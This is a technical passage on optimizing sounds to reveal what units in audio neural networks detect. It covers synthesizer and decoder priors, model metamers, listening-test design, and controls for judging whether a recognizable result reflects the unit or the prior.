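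They used a version of CLAP, which converts a sound and a text into vectors of 512 numbers each and scores the match by the product of the two:

$$a(\theta)=E_{\text{audio}}(s(\theta))\cdot E_{\text{text}}(p)$$

$s(\theta)$ is the sound the synthesizer makes with settings $\theta$, and $p$ is a text such as "chainsaw". The text vector stays fixed during the search, so it acts as the weights of a linear unit on top of the audio encoder. The same procedure would search for a sound that excites a dictionary feature if that feature's weights replaced the text vector.

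The synthesizer has 78 settings, each between 0 and 1. Some control a keyboard that plays one note at a time, a sine-wave oscillator, another oscillator that varies between a square wave and a sawtooth, and a noise generator. Others control how pitch and loudness change over time and how the sources mix. Two seconds of sound at 48,000 samples per second contain 96,000 numbers, so the 78 settings can produce only a tiny part of the possible waveforms.

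Gradient ascent worked poorly. The synthesizer is differentiable, but Cherep and colleagues found its gradients highly unstable, even after several attempts to fix them. Pitch may be one reason, because the derivative of $\sin(2\pi ft)$ with respect to frequency is $2\pi t\cos(2\pi ft)$, whose amplitude grows with time. At the end of a two-second sound, changing the frequency by a quarter of a hertz inverts the wave.

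They used an evolution strategy instead, which needs no gradients:

1. Propose a batch of settings, at random to begin with.
2. Generate a sound from each.
3. Score every sound with CLAP.
4. Use the scores to decide where to look for the next batch, and repeat.

With 100 candidates per batch and 300 rounds, the search takes about 97 seconds on a single graphics processor. It is practical because there are only 78 settings, whereas searching over 96,000 separate samples this way would be very difficult. The search also doesn't solve the problem of units that start switched off, because if a feature gives zero for every candidate, all the scores are equal and there is no direction to follow.

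The group compared synthesizers with 18 to 130 settings, and the one with 78 gave the best results. The largest could make more kinds of sound, but the search did not find better sounds with it within 300 rounds.

They then compared the synthesizer with two text-to-audio models, AudioGen and AudioLDM. The prompts were class names from AudioSet and from ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds.

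| Test | Synthesizer | AudioGen | AudioLDM | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP score, ESC-50 | 0.585 | 0.277 | 0.173 | 0.416 |
| Correct by classifier, 50 ESC-50 classes | 16.4% | 54.0% | 23.0% | – |
| Correct by classifier, 50 AudioSet classes | 26.2% | 51.6% | 17.4% | – |
| Correct by listeners, 10 AudioSet classes | 56.0% | 59.5% | 34.0% | – |

In the listening study, ten people each heard 60 sounds and chose a label for each from a list of ten, including "water tap", "bicycle bell" and "machine gun". Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Listeners' accuracy on the synthesizer's sounds was 56.0%, clearly better than on AudioLDM's, but the study was too small to distinguish it from their accuracy on AudioGen's. They were less confident about the synthesizer's sounds than about AudioGen's, and judged the synthesizer's to be more like artistic interpretations than realistic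 portrayals.

This is better evidence of recognition than the clarity ratings for the spoken commands, because listeners had to identify each sound. But the short list of labels made the task easier. Cherep and colleagues chose labels that covered a range of meanings, and only one of them plausibly fits a series of rapid noise bursts. Asking people to describe what they hear without a list would be closer to the situation of a researcher who doesn't know what a unit detects.

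The CLAP scores show that a search can go beyond real sounds even under a hard limit. The synthesizer's sounds scored higher than actual recordings, but a classifier trained on the ESC-50 classes recognized only 16.4% of them. The group interprets this as abstraction, comparing the sounds to sketches, and the listening study supports that reading for some labels. Some of the score may also come from features that only CLAP responds to.

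### What a synthesizer cannot express

Cherep and colleagues point out that their synthesizer suits brief, single sounds and not mixtures. Its list of parts implies other limits. It has no filter to shape the spectrum of its noise, so steady rain and a steady waterfall would sound alike. It also can't form the resonances of a vowel, because the shape of the oscillator's wave determines the relative strengths of the partials. Optimizing its settings for a unit that detects the vowel in "cat" would therefore produce some other sound.

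A synthesizer may be unable to produce even a simple sound accurately. For example, a unit might respond equally to partials at 200, 400 and 600 Hz and to nothing else. A 200 Hz sawtooth contains all three, with relative strengths of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, but it also contains partials at 800 Hz, 1,000 Hz and above, which the synthesizer cannot remove. A listener would hear a bright buzz, much of which has no effect on the unit.

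The search can also build the synthesizer. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation*, Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2026) started from very simple circuits and let an evolutionary algorithm add and remove parts. The algorithm sought sounds that scored highly in each of the 521 classes of YAMNet, an AudioSet classifier. It kept the best sound so far for every class, and a new sound could replace the best one in any class where it scored higher.

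After 300,000 trials, the sounds scored highly in most classes, but not in music genres such as flamenco, which is unsurprising for half-second sounds from a single circuit. Each class had an average of 34.3 successive best sounds during a run, of which 21.7 were direct offspring of another class's best sound. This suggests that a sound that strongly activates one unit can be a good starting point for another. However, separate searches for ten classes produced higher average scores, with much more complex circuits.

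Many of the high scores depended on details of one version of a sound. The circuits can play at any length, and changing the length of a violin note doesn't change its class. Yet circuits that were best for a class at one length often gave unconvincing results at another. Jónsson and colleagues judged the sounds only by informal listening among themselves, so the scores are evidence of what activates YAMNet, not of what people can recognize.

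### Testing what a decoder covers

Like a GAN, a decoder or synthesizer may return a clear sound even when it can't produce the one a unit detects. Nguyen and colleagues' image decoder had a similar limitation. It produced realistic pictures for most hidden neurons but handled human and animal faces badly, so a neuron that detects faces could easily be mistaken for one that detects something else.

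An experimenter can check for such gaps before starting the search. Take a real clip $x$ that strongly excites the unit, encode and decode it, and measure how much of the response survives:

$$c=\frac{a(d(e(x)))-a_0}{a(x)-a_0}$$

As before, $a_0$ is the average response to noise. Suppose noise gives a "dog bark" score of −7, a real bark gives 8 and the decoded bark gives −4. Then $c$ is $3/15$, or 0.2, and the decoder has lost most of what excites the unit. We would probably learn little about the unit by searching through this decoder.

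The encoder can also cause a low value of $c$. One can test for this by starting from the code $e(x)$ and adjusting it until the decoded spectrogram is as close as possible to the original. If the score then rises to 5, $c$ becomes 0.8, which shows that the decoder could produce a suitable sound but the encoder gave it a poor code. It is best to match only the spectrogram in this step, because a search that also used the unit's response might restore that response with a completely different sound.

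Listening to the decoded clip is necessary for the same reason. A speech decoder might turn a cello note into a hummed vowel that activates the unit just as strongly. $c$ would then be close to 1 even though the decoder can't produce a cello sound.

Synthesizers usually have no encoder, so the experimenter has to search for settings that imitate the clip. A poor imitation may mean that the search failed rather than that the synthesizer can't make the sound. Running the same search on sounds the synthesizer made gives a baseline, since a perfect match exists for each one. An untrained network can copy almost anything given enough steps, so its test should use the same number of steps as the planned search.

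A second version of the test uses noise that an unconstrained search has optimized for the unit. Here $c$ should be close to zero, because a response that remains after encoding and decoding shows that the decoder can reproduce the patterns it is meant to exclude. A decoder passes both versions if, after encoding and decoding, the unit still responds to real barks but responds little to the optimized noise.

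Both versions should use many clips, because a decoder may handle a small dog's yap well and a large dog's bark badly. The test still covers only recorded sounds, so a high $c$ can't rule out that a unit responds most strongly to a sound missing from both the collection and the decoder's range.

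## Recognizable to the network, to another network or to a listener

Researchers call an optimized sound recognizable in at least four senses:

- The optimized network accepts it. The classifier that guided the search labels the sound "left", for example.
- An independently trained network accepts it, although the search never used that network's gradient.
- A listener who knows the label judges it clear.
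- A listener who does not know the label identifies it.

The search directly optimizes for recognition by the target network, so success there is weak evidence that another network or a listener will recognize the sound. Soomro and colleagues measured recognition by the target network and by another network, then collected clarity ratings from listeners who had seen the intended word. Those ratings test only whether people can hear a word they already expect. Cherep and colleagues tested whether listeners could identify a sound without being told what it was, though the listeners chose from a list of ten labels. Experiments on speech show that even a sound people can identify may not be recognized by a good network.

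### Sine-wave speech

Sine-wave speech shows how much a listener's knowledge matters. To make it, researchers track the formants of a recorded sentence and replace each one with a single pure tone:

$$x(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}A_i(t)\sin\!\left(2\pi\int_0^t F_i(s)\,ds\right)$$

$F_i(t)$ is the frequency of formant $i$ at time $t$, and $A_i(t)$ is its strength. In a spoken vowel, the formants determine which harmonic partials are loudest. The sine-wave version has only three tones, whose frequencies usually aren't multiples of any one pitch. Haskins Laboratories' *Demos*, a web page with audio examples, explains that the method discards every acoustic attribute of speech except the changing pattern of resonances.

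In *Speech perception without traditional speech cues* (1981), listeners identified a three-tone copy of an utterance despite its obviously unnatural sound. But people who aren't expecting speech often hear none. *Modeling perception and behavior in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis* compares the usual first impression to aliens or birdsong. According to *Rapid Enhancement of Subcortical Neural Responses to Sine-Wave Speech*, listeners can understand much of this kind of speech after minimal instruction or training, a change that comes from the listener because the waveform stays the same.

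Knowing that a sound is speech can help a listener recognize it, as can knowing which word it contains. Listeners who aren't told the word but choose from a list of 35 spoken commands still learn from the list that the sound is speech. If they correctly pick "left", they may have needed the list to hear any speech at all.

People rate degraded speech as clearer when they are told the word. *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech* (Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues, 2013) used noise-vocoded speech, which keeps the changing loudness of each frequency band but fills the bands with noise. Written text raised the reported clarity most when it appeared before the speech. The effect declined when the text came more than 120 milliseconds after the speech began.

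Showing listeners a label can also hide differences between sounds. *Lexical Effects on the Perceived Clarity of Noise-Vocoded Speech* compared sentences with easy and hard words at three levels of degradation. At the mildest level, listeners rated easy words as clearer than hard ones only when they had not seen matching text. An experimenter who shows the label while comparing two priors might therefore find no difference between them even if one produces much better speech.

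### Model metamers

The most carefully controlled listening tests of gradient-optimized sounds come from work on model metamers, synthetic inputs that produce nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a given natural input. In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip, out of 793 possible words. Its input was a cochleagram, a kind of spectrogram from a fixed model of the ear with 171 filters. They made each metamer by feature inversion, starting from random noise and adjusting the waveform for 15,000 steps to match a natural clip's activations at one layer. They kept the result only if the network predicted the same word for both sounds and their activations matched much better than those of randomly paired recordings, based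 on a million such pairs.

The search used no smoothness penalty or learned prior, and it needed no vocoder because it adjusted the waveform directly. So neither a learned prior nor a vocoder could add speech to the result.

Sixteen listeners chose from 587 possible words for each sound. They recognized metamers from the word network's early layers but not from its deep ones.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with two other word-recognition networks, a nine-stage convolutional network and a ResNet50. There were 400 clips, each with a different word. Twenty listeners typed their answers, and the program accepted any of 793 words, so a random guess would be right 0.13% of the time. People had identified about 86% of natural clips in an earlier laboratory version of the task,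 and the online listeners did about as well.

For both networks, listeners recognized metamers from late stages much less often, while the networks' own recognition stayed high. The researchers say the late-stage metamers sound like noise. Network depth therefore has much the same effect as in Krug and Stober's activation maximization, but here listeners confirmed it.

### Words that people hear and a network misses

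The 2019 experiment also included a network with random, untrained weights, whose metamers are hard to classify under any single definition of recognizable. Listeners who were not given the label could recognize the words in metamers from every convolutional layer of this network, but not in those from the fully connected layer at the top. Yet a network with the same architecture, trained on the word task, recognized these metamers poorly.

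Feather and colleagues take this as evidence that training adds invariances, meaning changes to the sound that no longer affect the network's activations. The untrained convolutional layers presumably discard little that people need to understand a word. But metamers generated from those layers still differ from the original recordings, and the trained network is apparently sensitive to some of the differences.

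A recognizable metamer therefore does not prove that a layer has learned anything about speech. The 2023 paper points out that a model which copied its input would pass the test, because its only metamer would be the original sound.

The choice of recording also affects whether metamers are recognizable. When the 2019 group trained the same architecture to classify background sounds instead of words, the network's speech metamers became unrecognizable at earlier layers. This task didn't require the network to preserve words, so metamers of rain or barking would test it more fairly. A network trained on both tasks produced speech metamers about as recognizable as those from the word-trained network.

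### Matching a layer and exciting a unit

A metamer has to meet far more constraints than a sound optimized for one unit. Suppose the input has $d$ numbers. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, count the directions in which an input can change slightly without changing a layer's activations:

$$\text{free directions}=d-r$$

Here $r$ is the rank of the layer's Jacobian, or the number of independent ways a small change to the input can affect the layer. Their networks process graphs, but the formula also holds for sound. Two seconds at 16,000 samples per second give $d=32{,}000$. If a layer has 1,000 activations that can vary independently, matching all of them leaves 31,000 free directions. Holding a single unit at its natural response leaves 31,999.

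A metamer test is stricter in this respect because the sound must reproduce the layer's whole pattern of activations, including the units that are off. If every later layer depends only on this one, all later activations match too. Activation maximization constrains only one activation, so the other 999 can take combinations that no recording produces.

Activation maximization can return noise even when the search keeps a unit within its normal range. A late-stage metamer produces nearly the same response in every unit of the layer as a real spoken word does, but people still hear noise. For each of these units, some noise-like sound therefore excites it about as strongly as the word does, and the unit's response alone cannot steer a search away from that sound.

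Metamers are also less informative because they show what a layer ignores but not which sounds a particular unit responds to most strongly.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognize. At each training step, an algorithm finds a small change to the input that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. Feather and colleagues tried this in 2023 with changes to the waveform and with changes to the cochleagram.

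Adversarial training with waveform changes made the metamers significantly more recognizable to listeners for four of the five networks tested. Training with cochleagram changes improved recognition further for both architectures. Random changes of the same size did not help as much, so the gain depended on the direction of the changes. Even after adversarial training, many late-stage metamers remained unrecognizable.

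The earlier "dog bark" filter is mostly noise. Adversarial training would find that noise and teach the network to ignore it, leaving more of the bark in the filter, which may be why this training helps.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Across 17 audio networks, resistance to adversarial changes correlated with how well people recognized the metamers (0.63). Most of that correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest, and there was no obvious relationship among the adversarially trained ones.

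For images, the group also tried adding a smoothness penalty to the search instead of changing the network. The penalty made an ordinary network's metamers easier to recognize, but adversarial training helped more. The researchers add that it isn't obvious what penalty to use for audio. Adversarial training doesn't help someone studying an existing network, because it would change that network.

### Using other networks as listeners

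Testing a sound on another network is much cheaper than recruiting people, and the 2023 study supports doing so, at least for metamers. Feather and colleagues presented each network's metamers to all the other networks and averaged their accuracy. Across 144 stages of audio networks, this average correlated strongly with human recognition. They conclude that many of the invariances behind unrecognizable metamers are specific to individual networks.

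The result depends on having a varied panel. All the audio networks in the study took a cochleagram as input, and the researchers suspect that this shared input helped metamers transfer between them. In 2019 they found that a network trained from a different random start recognized metamers less well if they were made by optimizing the cochleagram directly instead of the waveform. This may be because a directly optimized cochleagram need not correspond to any real sound. Soomro and colleagues' second classifier had the same design as their first, so its 67.5% accuracy may overstate how well an unrelated network would do.

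Networks can also share a weakness that people don't have. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) tested convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks on repackaged speech, which is made by cutting speech into short pieces, compressing each piece in time and inserting silence after it. For example, compressing a 250-millisecond piece by a factor of three and adding 167 milliseconds of silence restores its original duration.

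People understand heavily compressed speech much better when inserted silences make up for the lost time. None of the networks improved this way at any setting, and they got steadily worse as the silences grew longer. A panel of such networks would therefore reject speech that people can understand, so agreement among networks is useful for screening sounds before a listening test but cannot replace the test.

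### Metamers from several networks

If the noise in a metamer is peculiar to one network, matching several networks at once should remove some of it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with images. The search rotated through a group of networks, taking ten steps to match each network's activations to those for a reference image before moving to the next. One group consisted of four convolutional networks, including AlexNet and two ResNets.

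The measure of success was how often about 25 other networks gave the metamer the expected class. For metamers from layers 80% of the way through each network, they did so 41.9% of the time on average, compared with under 20% in most of the research group's previous experiments. The benefit depended on the type of network. Groups of ordinary transformers produced images that were neither natural-looking nor recognizable, while groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified.

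"Recognizable" here means recognizable to other networks, as the study included no human test. There also appears to be no published version for sound.

A linear example shows what to expect from adding networks. Suppose $K$ networks each have a "dog bark" filter like the earlier one, with 1% bark and 99% noise, and the bark pattern is the same in all of them. If the noise patterns are all at right angles to one another, averaging the filters keeps the bark at full strength and divides the noise energy by $K$. The bark's share of the energy in the best input is then

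$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99/K}=\frac{K}{K+99}$$

With four networks the share is only 3.9%, and it takes 99 networks to reach half. Deep networks aren't linear, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that optimizing a sound for a handful of networks may still require a prior. Noise patterns that the networks share, perhaps because they have the same architecture or training data, would not average out at all.

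The method works most naturally when the target is a class, because several classifiers can have a "dog bark" output, but the 412th dimension of one encoder has no counterpart in another. The other networks also act as a prior on the result. If the original network detects barks partly from microphone hiss, a search that must also score highly on three other classifiers may remove the hiss, and with it the evidence of that flaw.

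### Designing a listening test

Only people can establish the fourth kind of recognition. Numerical scores such as the Fréchet distance used for the singing detector depend on a network's responses, so they can't show what a listener hears. A good test hides the label and, if possible, asks listeners to describe the sound in their own words before letting them choose from a list. The difference between the two answers shows how much the list helped.

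The report of the test should state the chance level, which is 1 in 35, or 2.9%, for the spoken commands. A listener who guesses once for each command will get one right on average, three or more right about 8% of the time, and four or more right less than 2% of the time.

Chance can be a misleading baseline for a single command. Suppose a decoder turns random codes into a murmur that listeners label "no" 20% of the time. Sounds optimized for "no" could then score 20%, about seven times chance, even if optimization made no audible difference. A suitable control is a set of unoptimized samples from the same prior, rendered in the same way. The comparison has to be made for each command because an equal average over all 35 would hide any listener bias. Every answer is correct for exactly one command, so the control samples would always average 2.9%.

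Natural clips passed through the same vocoder can also provide the ceiling that the test needs. The 2019 metamer experiment had a similar condition, with sounds that matched natural ones only in the output of the fixed ear model, not in any of the network's layers.

For each command, let $p$ be the accuracy for optimized sounds, $p_0$ the accuracy for unoptimized samples and $p_c$ the accuracy for natural clips after the vocoder. The share of the possible improvement that the search achieved is

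$$s=\frac{p-p_0}{p_c-p_0}$$

If listeners correctly identify "no" in 50% of optimized sounds, 20% of unoptimized ones and 90% of natural clips, then $s$ is 30/70, or about 0.43. The 50% would be hard to interpret without the unoptimized sounds as a control and the natural clips as a ceiling.

Listeners should not hear a natural clip of "left" before an optimized one, because the natural clip could help them recognize the word. *Susceptibility to auditory hallucinations is associated with spontaneous but not directed modulation* notes that sine-wave speech typically becomes comprehensible after people have heard just two or three of the original sentences. Feather and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each listener only one version of each clip, either natural speech or a metamer.

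Their screening is also worth copying, because without it low scores might reflect poor headphones or inattention instead of poor sounds. Of 377 people who took a headphone check, 224 passed. Of those, 154 got at least five of 12 trial sounds right and went on to the main test. Each listener heard 16 easy recordings of single words scattered through the session, and the group excluded anyone who missed more than one. After further exclusions, 120 listeners remained across six experiments.

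An experimenter can measure the effect of the label by playing the same sounds to two groups and telling only one of them the intended word. *Intelligibility improves perception of timing changes in speech* used a similar design, training only some listeners with sine-wave speech. Adding sounds that contain no word would show how much people imagine. The experimenter can make them by flipping a sound's frequencies so that high becomes low, a method that *Modeling perception and behavior in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis* describes for a close relative of sine-wave speech. If listeners told to expect "left" rate the flipped sound as highly as the original, their ratings are no evidence that the original contains the word.

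Internal units have no correct label to hide from listeners. An alternative, based on the image experiment by Fel and colleagues, would be to have listeners hear the optimized sounds and then predict which of two new recordings excites the unit more. Random guessing would be right half the time. A second group would hear only unoptimized samples from the same prior, to measure how well people can predict without information about the unit.

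## What a recognizable sound shows about the unit

Suppose a search returns a sound that most listeners, without seeing a label, identify as a dog bark. To conclude that the unit detects barks, a researcher needs three premises:

1. The sound strongly excites the unit.
2. Its bark-like character comes from the unit and not from the prior.
3. The unit responds in the same way to ordinary recordings.

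The first premise is easy to check, but the other two are harder, partly because strengthening the prior tends to make the second less plausible and the third more plausible.

### Checking the response

A search that maximizes a response can still produce something the network barely recognizes. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested images that older methods had optimized for the class outputs of ResNet50, an image classifier. ResNet50 gave the intended label to only 21% of the images from a Fourier parameterization and 29% of those with fixed magnitudes. On inspection, the older methods seemed to add irrelevant features that misled the classifier. An audio experimenter should therefore test the finished sound on the network without the random shifts or masks used in the search.

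A claim that a unit responds strongly also needs a baseline. *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026) scores a neuron by its peak response to each real clip minus its peak response to Gaussian noise of the same length and roughly the same mean and variance. If an optimized sound replaced the real clip, a high score would show that the unit responds to more than loudness. But a unit that detects hiss would score close to zero because the noise is also hiss, so the best real recordings are a better comparison for that unit.

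A unit's strong response to an optimized sound is weak evidence of what that unit detects if the sound excites the whole layer. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimized pictures using a network that predicts human brain activity. Pictures that maximized the prediction for one brain region tended to raise the predictions for many others, so they subtracted the average prediction for the rest of the cortex. Even then, the picture for the visual region V3 gave a higher prediction for its neighbour V4 (0.251) than for V3 (0.179). One can make the same check in an audio encoder by measuring every unit's response to the optimized sound, in standard deviations of that unit's responses to recordings.

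### The objection to strong priors

Krug and Stober could not interpret the inputs they had optimized for a letter, so they considered a stronger prior, such as a GAN. But they objected that stronger regularization makes it harder to find what the network has learned, because it favours resemblance to data over insight into the model. Bladon and Bent object to image generators for the same reason, since a face-shaped result may come from the faces a generator can produce instead of from the region's response to faces.

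*Feature Visualization* gives the main argument for constraining the search. Without constraints, the search ends in adversarial examples, which are interesting but don't explain how a network behaves in real use. The article also notes that weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but give results less connected to real use, while strong ones give realistic results but may bring the correlations back.

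These arguments concern different premises, so both can be right. Krug and Stober question the second premise, that the sound's recognizable character comes from the unit. The reply concerns the third premise, because a unit's response to strange noise may have little to do with its response to speech. Neither argument establishes whether a particular vowel or burst of noise shows what the unit detects.

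In their 2019 survey of activation maximization, Nguyen and colleagues note that some optimized images suggest a network has learned local features, but they question whether it also learned the global structure. In speech, a generator that produces whole words might return "seven" for a unit that detects only the "v". Cutting the word into pieces and measuring the unit's response to each would show how much of the word it needs.

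### A vowel, a hiss and a tone

A hypothetical unit shows how a prior can mislead even when the search works perfectly. Suppose the unit responds only to the share of a sound's energy that lies between 700 and 1,100 Hz:

$$a(x)=\frac{E_{700\text{–}1100}(x)}{E_{\text{total}}(x)}$$

The response doesn't depend on volume and cannot exceed 1. Voices, pitch and timing play no part in it.

If the prior is a generator trained on speech, the search will probably return the vowel in "father". In a typical man's voice, the two lowest formants of this vowel lie near 700 and 1,100 Hz, so an unusually large share of its energy falls in the band. If the prior is a synthesizer with a noise source and an adjustable filter, the search returns noise confined to the band. If the synthesizer has only a single sine-wave oscillator, the search returns a plain tone.

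| Prior | Optimized sound | Response (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech generator | "ah" | 0.6 |
| Filtered noise | A band of hiss | 1.0 |
| Sine-wave oscillator | A tone between 700 and 1,100 Hz | 1.0 |

If ordinary speech gives about 0.1 on average, the vowel strongly excites the unit. Real recordings of "ah" do too, so the third premise also holds. Ranking a collection of speech by response would put the same vowel at the top. "Responds to ah" is a fairly good description if the network will only ever run on speech, but it fails when the recordings include a fan or a flute with energy in the same band.

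The experimenter can expose the mistake by editing the vowel. Replacing its partials with noise that has the same spectrum turns the voice into a whisper but leaves the response at 0.6. Filtering out everything between 700 and 1,100 Hz reduces the response to zero, although a voice is still audible.

### Controls for the prior

Controls can separate the unit's contribution from the prior's. The experimenter asks listeners whether they hear a voice and, separately, whether they hear "ah". For the band-energy unit, the answers might look like this (the percentages are invented):

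| Sounds | A voice | "Ah" |
|---|---|---|
| Speech prior, optimized for the unit | 95% | 80% |
| Speech prior, no optimization | 93% | 12% |
| Speech prior, random targets | 92% | 15% |
| Speech prior, untrained network | 94% | 18% |
| Speech prior, response minimized | 90% | 1% |
| Filtered-noise prior, optimized for the unit | 2% | 4% |

Let $q(u,p)$ be the percentage of listeners who report a quality when the target is $u$ and the prior is $p$. If $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are random targets, the part that depends on this particular unit is

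$$\Delta=q(u,p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}q(v_k,p)$$

In the example, $\Delta$ is 3 percentage points for "a voice" and 65 for "ah". The voice comes from the prior, since at least 90% of listeners hear one whatever the target. The vowel depends on the unit, but anyone who used only the speech prior would conclude that the unit detects "ah", because all the speech controls support this. Only the filtered-noise prior shows that the unit can activate without a voice or a vowel.

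Optimizing sounds for random targets gives a baseline that, unlike unoptimized samples, includes the effects optimization has regardless of the unit, such as pushing a latent code to extremes. A suitable random target is $v\cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the layer's activation vector and $v$ is a random direction. A fair baseline needs many such directions. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in image networks often seem interpretable too, though less often than single neurons do. One recognizable result is therefore weak evidence that a unit is special.

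Researchers can use an untrained network to test whether the architecture could be responsible for a recognizable result. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, used networks with random weights to reconstruct images from white noise and to synthesize textures. The textures were almost indistinguishable from those made with a trained network, so convincing structure doesn't prove that a network has learned anything. The results don't show that activation maximization would work equally well without training, because in both tasks a real picture supplied the target.

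Minimization uses the same unit and prior but searches for sounds that lower the unit's activation. The best audio example is the singing detector that Mishra and colleagues studied, where one direction produces vocal sounds and the other produces non-vocal sounds. If both directions produce the same harsh or repetitive quality, it probably comes from the search. For a unit with a ReLU, the target should again be the value before the ReLU.

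A more demanding control is to change what the network learned. In their 2016 work on generators, Nguyen and colleagues applied the same image prior to networks trained on cut-up, recoloured or blurred photographs. They took the results as evidence that the prior was not strong enough to produce beautiful images every time. The audio equivalent would be to train a second classifier on recordings with shuffled syllables. If a search through the same speech generator still returned fluent words for this classifier, the fluency would have to come from the generator.

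Searching for many targets with identical settings also helps. Bladon and Bent did this for seven brain regions, with five random starts each and no generative model. The pictures for the early visual regions contained small edges, and the patterns grew larger and more organized from V1 to V4. The pictures for a motion region had streaks, and those for a face region had eyes, noses and mouths. Since only the target changed, the prior cannot explain these differences. The pictures for a scene region consisted of straight lines, which they declined to interpret as buildings or landscapes.

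### Stronger than a real face

The same study shows why the third premise can fail even when the second holds. Its brain model, TRIBE v2, predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the activations of a video network. The search adjusted a greyscale picture for 3,000 steps to raise the prediction for the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects. The prediction was 0.339 for the optimized picture, 0.080 for a portrait photograph, 0.039 for a line drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise.

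The optimized picture drove the predicted region about four times as strongly as the photograph, but the exact ratio isn't very informative because the comparison used only one photograph. Bladon and Bent conclude that the search found a pattern that excites the model's face-related features more than a photograph can. They caution that the model does not treat the picture as a face in any everyday sense.

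A linear unit shows how different the two inputs could be. At fixed energy, its response is proportional to $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the best possible input. If the best input produces a response of 0.339 and a recording with the same energy produces 0.080, then $\cos\theta$ is 0.236 and $\theta$ is about 76 degrees. Only $0.236^2$, or about 6%, of the recording's energy lies along the direction of the best input. The other 94% has no effect on the unit, although it may include most of what a listener uses to recognize the recording.

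The strongest response may not give the clearest result either. Among the five pictures for the face region, the one with the highest response was not clearly the most face-like. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative pictures by eye, but a researcher who expects a face and picks the most face-like picture makes the expected conclusion look stronger. They also replaced one of the five published pictures with the clearest face their method had produced, although they report facial features in all five. An audio study could avoid this problem by publishing every result, or by choosing results with a rule fixed before listening.

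### What a maximum leaves out

We can infer very little about a function's other values from where it reaches its maximum. Two units could both respond most strongly to the same synthetic bark, with a response of 10, so activation maximization would return that sound for both. But one unit might have a response of 9 to all real barks, while the other has a response of 0 to them and responds to sneezes.

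*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves this point as a theorem. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest responses and the inputs that produce them, and uses a fixed rule to predict its responses to other inputs. Without strong assumptions about the unit, any such rule will be wrong by at least half the range on some input for some unit with the same extremes. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range, so no rule can guarantee a smaller error. The result also covers neural networks that fit their training data as well as possible.

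To demonstrate the problem, the group also added a small circuit to an image classifier. The circuit included a detector that told photographs from optimized images with 99.5% accuracy. It passed on the output of a feather unit for photographs and of a doughnut unit for optimized images. Activation maximization therefore produced a doughnut for a unit that, when shown photographs, responded only to feathers. With a circuit like this on every class output, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

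Nobody expects an ordinary network to contain such a circuit, and a worst-case theorem does not establish how often the method misleads in practice. The group's third test is more relevant because it used an unmodified network. It compared, layer by layer, how the network processed optimized images and photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for optimized images differed from those for same-class photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. Similarity to the same-class photographs rose only in the last third.

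This test would work for audio without much change. Let $\rho_l(A,B)$ be the average rank correlation between the layer-$l$ activations for sounds in groups $A$ and $B$. The score for a sound optimized for "dog bark" is

$$s_l=\frac{\rho_l(\text{optimized},\text{barks})-\rho_l(\text{barks},\text{other sounds})}{\rho_l(\text{barks},\text{barks})-\rho_l(\text{barks},\text{other sounds})}$$

If real barks correlate at 0.60 with one another and at 0.20 with other sounds, and the optimized sound correlates at 0.25 with real barks, the score is $0.05/0.40$, or about 0.13. The network is then processing the optimized sound differently from real barks, even though it reaches "dog bark" for both. Geirhos and colleagues stress that a low score is a good reason to doubt the result, but a high one would not prove it trustworthy. They recommend using optimized images to explore a network but not to confirm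 a hypothesis, and always combining them with other evidence such as dataset examples.

### Units with several preferred sounds

All three premises can be true of barks and still leave half the story out. For example, a unit might respond to coughs as well:

$$a(x)=\max\bigl(a_{\text{bark}}(x),\,a_{\text{cough}}(x)\bigr)$$

The gradient depends only on the larger term, so gradient ascent moves towards whichever sound the starting noise favours. If barks can reach an activation of 10 and coughs only 8, a researcher who keeps the best of several runs will always report a bark.

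A diversity term can bring out the second sound. *Feature Visualization* optimizes several inputs together and adds

$$C=-\sum_a\sum_{b\ne a}\frac{G_a\cdot G_b}{\|G_a\|\,\|G_b\|}$$

For a sound $a$, the matrix $G_a$ records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds together, summed over time. Delaying the sound hardly changes $G_a$, so the same bark at two different times does not count as two different sounds.

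Suppose two barks have a similarity of 1, while a bark and a cough have a similarity of 0.2. With a weight of $\mu$ on $C$, two barks score $20-2\mu$ and a bark with a cough scores $18-0.4\mu$, so the mixed pair scores higher when $\mu$ is above 1.25. Even if the unit did not respond to coughs at all, a large enough $\mu$ would still force the second sound to be something other than a bark. The article warns that the pressure to differ can add unrelated features. A sound should therefore count as one of the unit's preferred sounds only if it excites the unit about as strongly as good recordings do.

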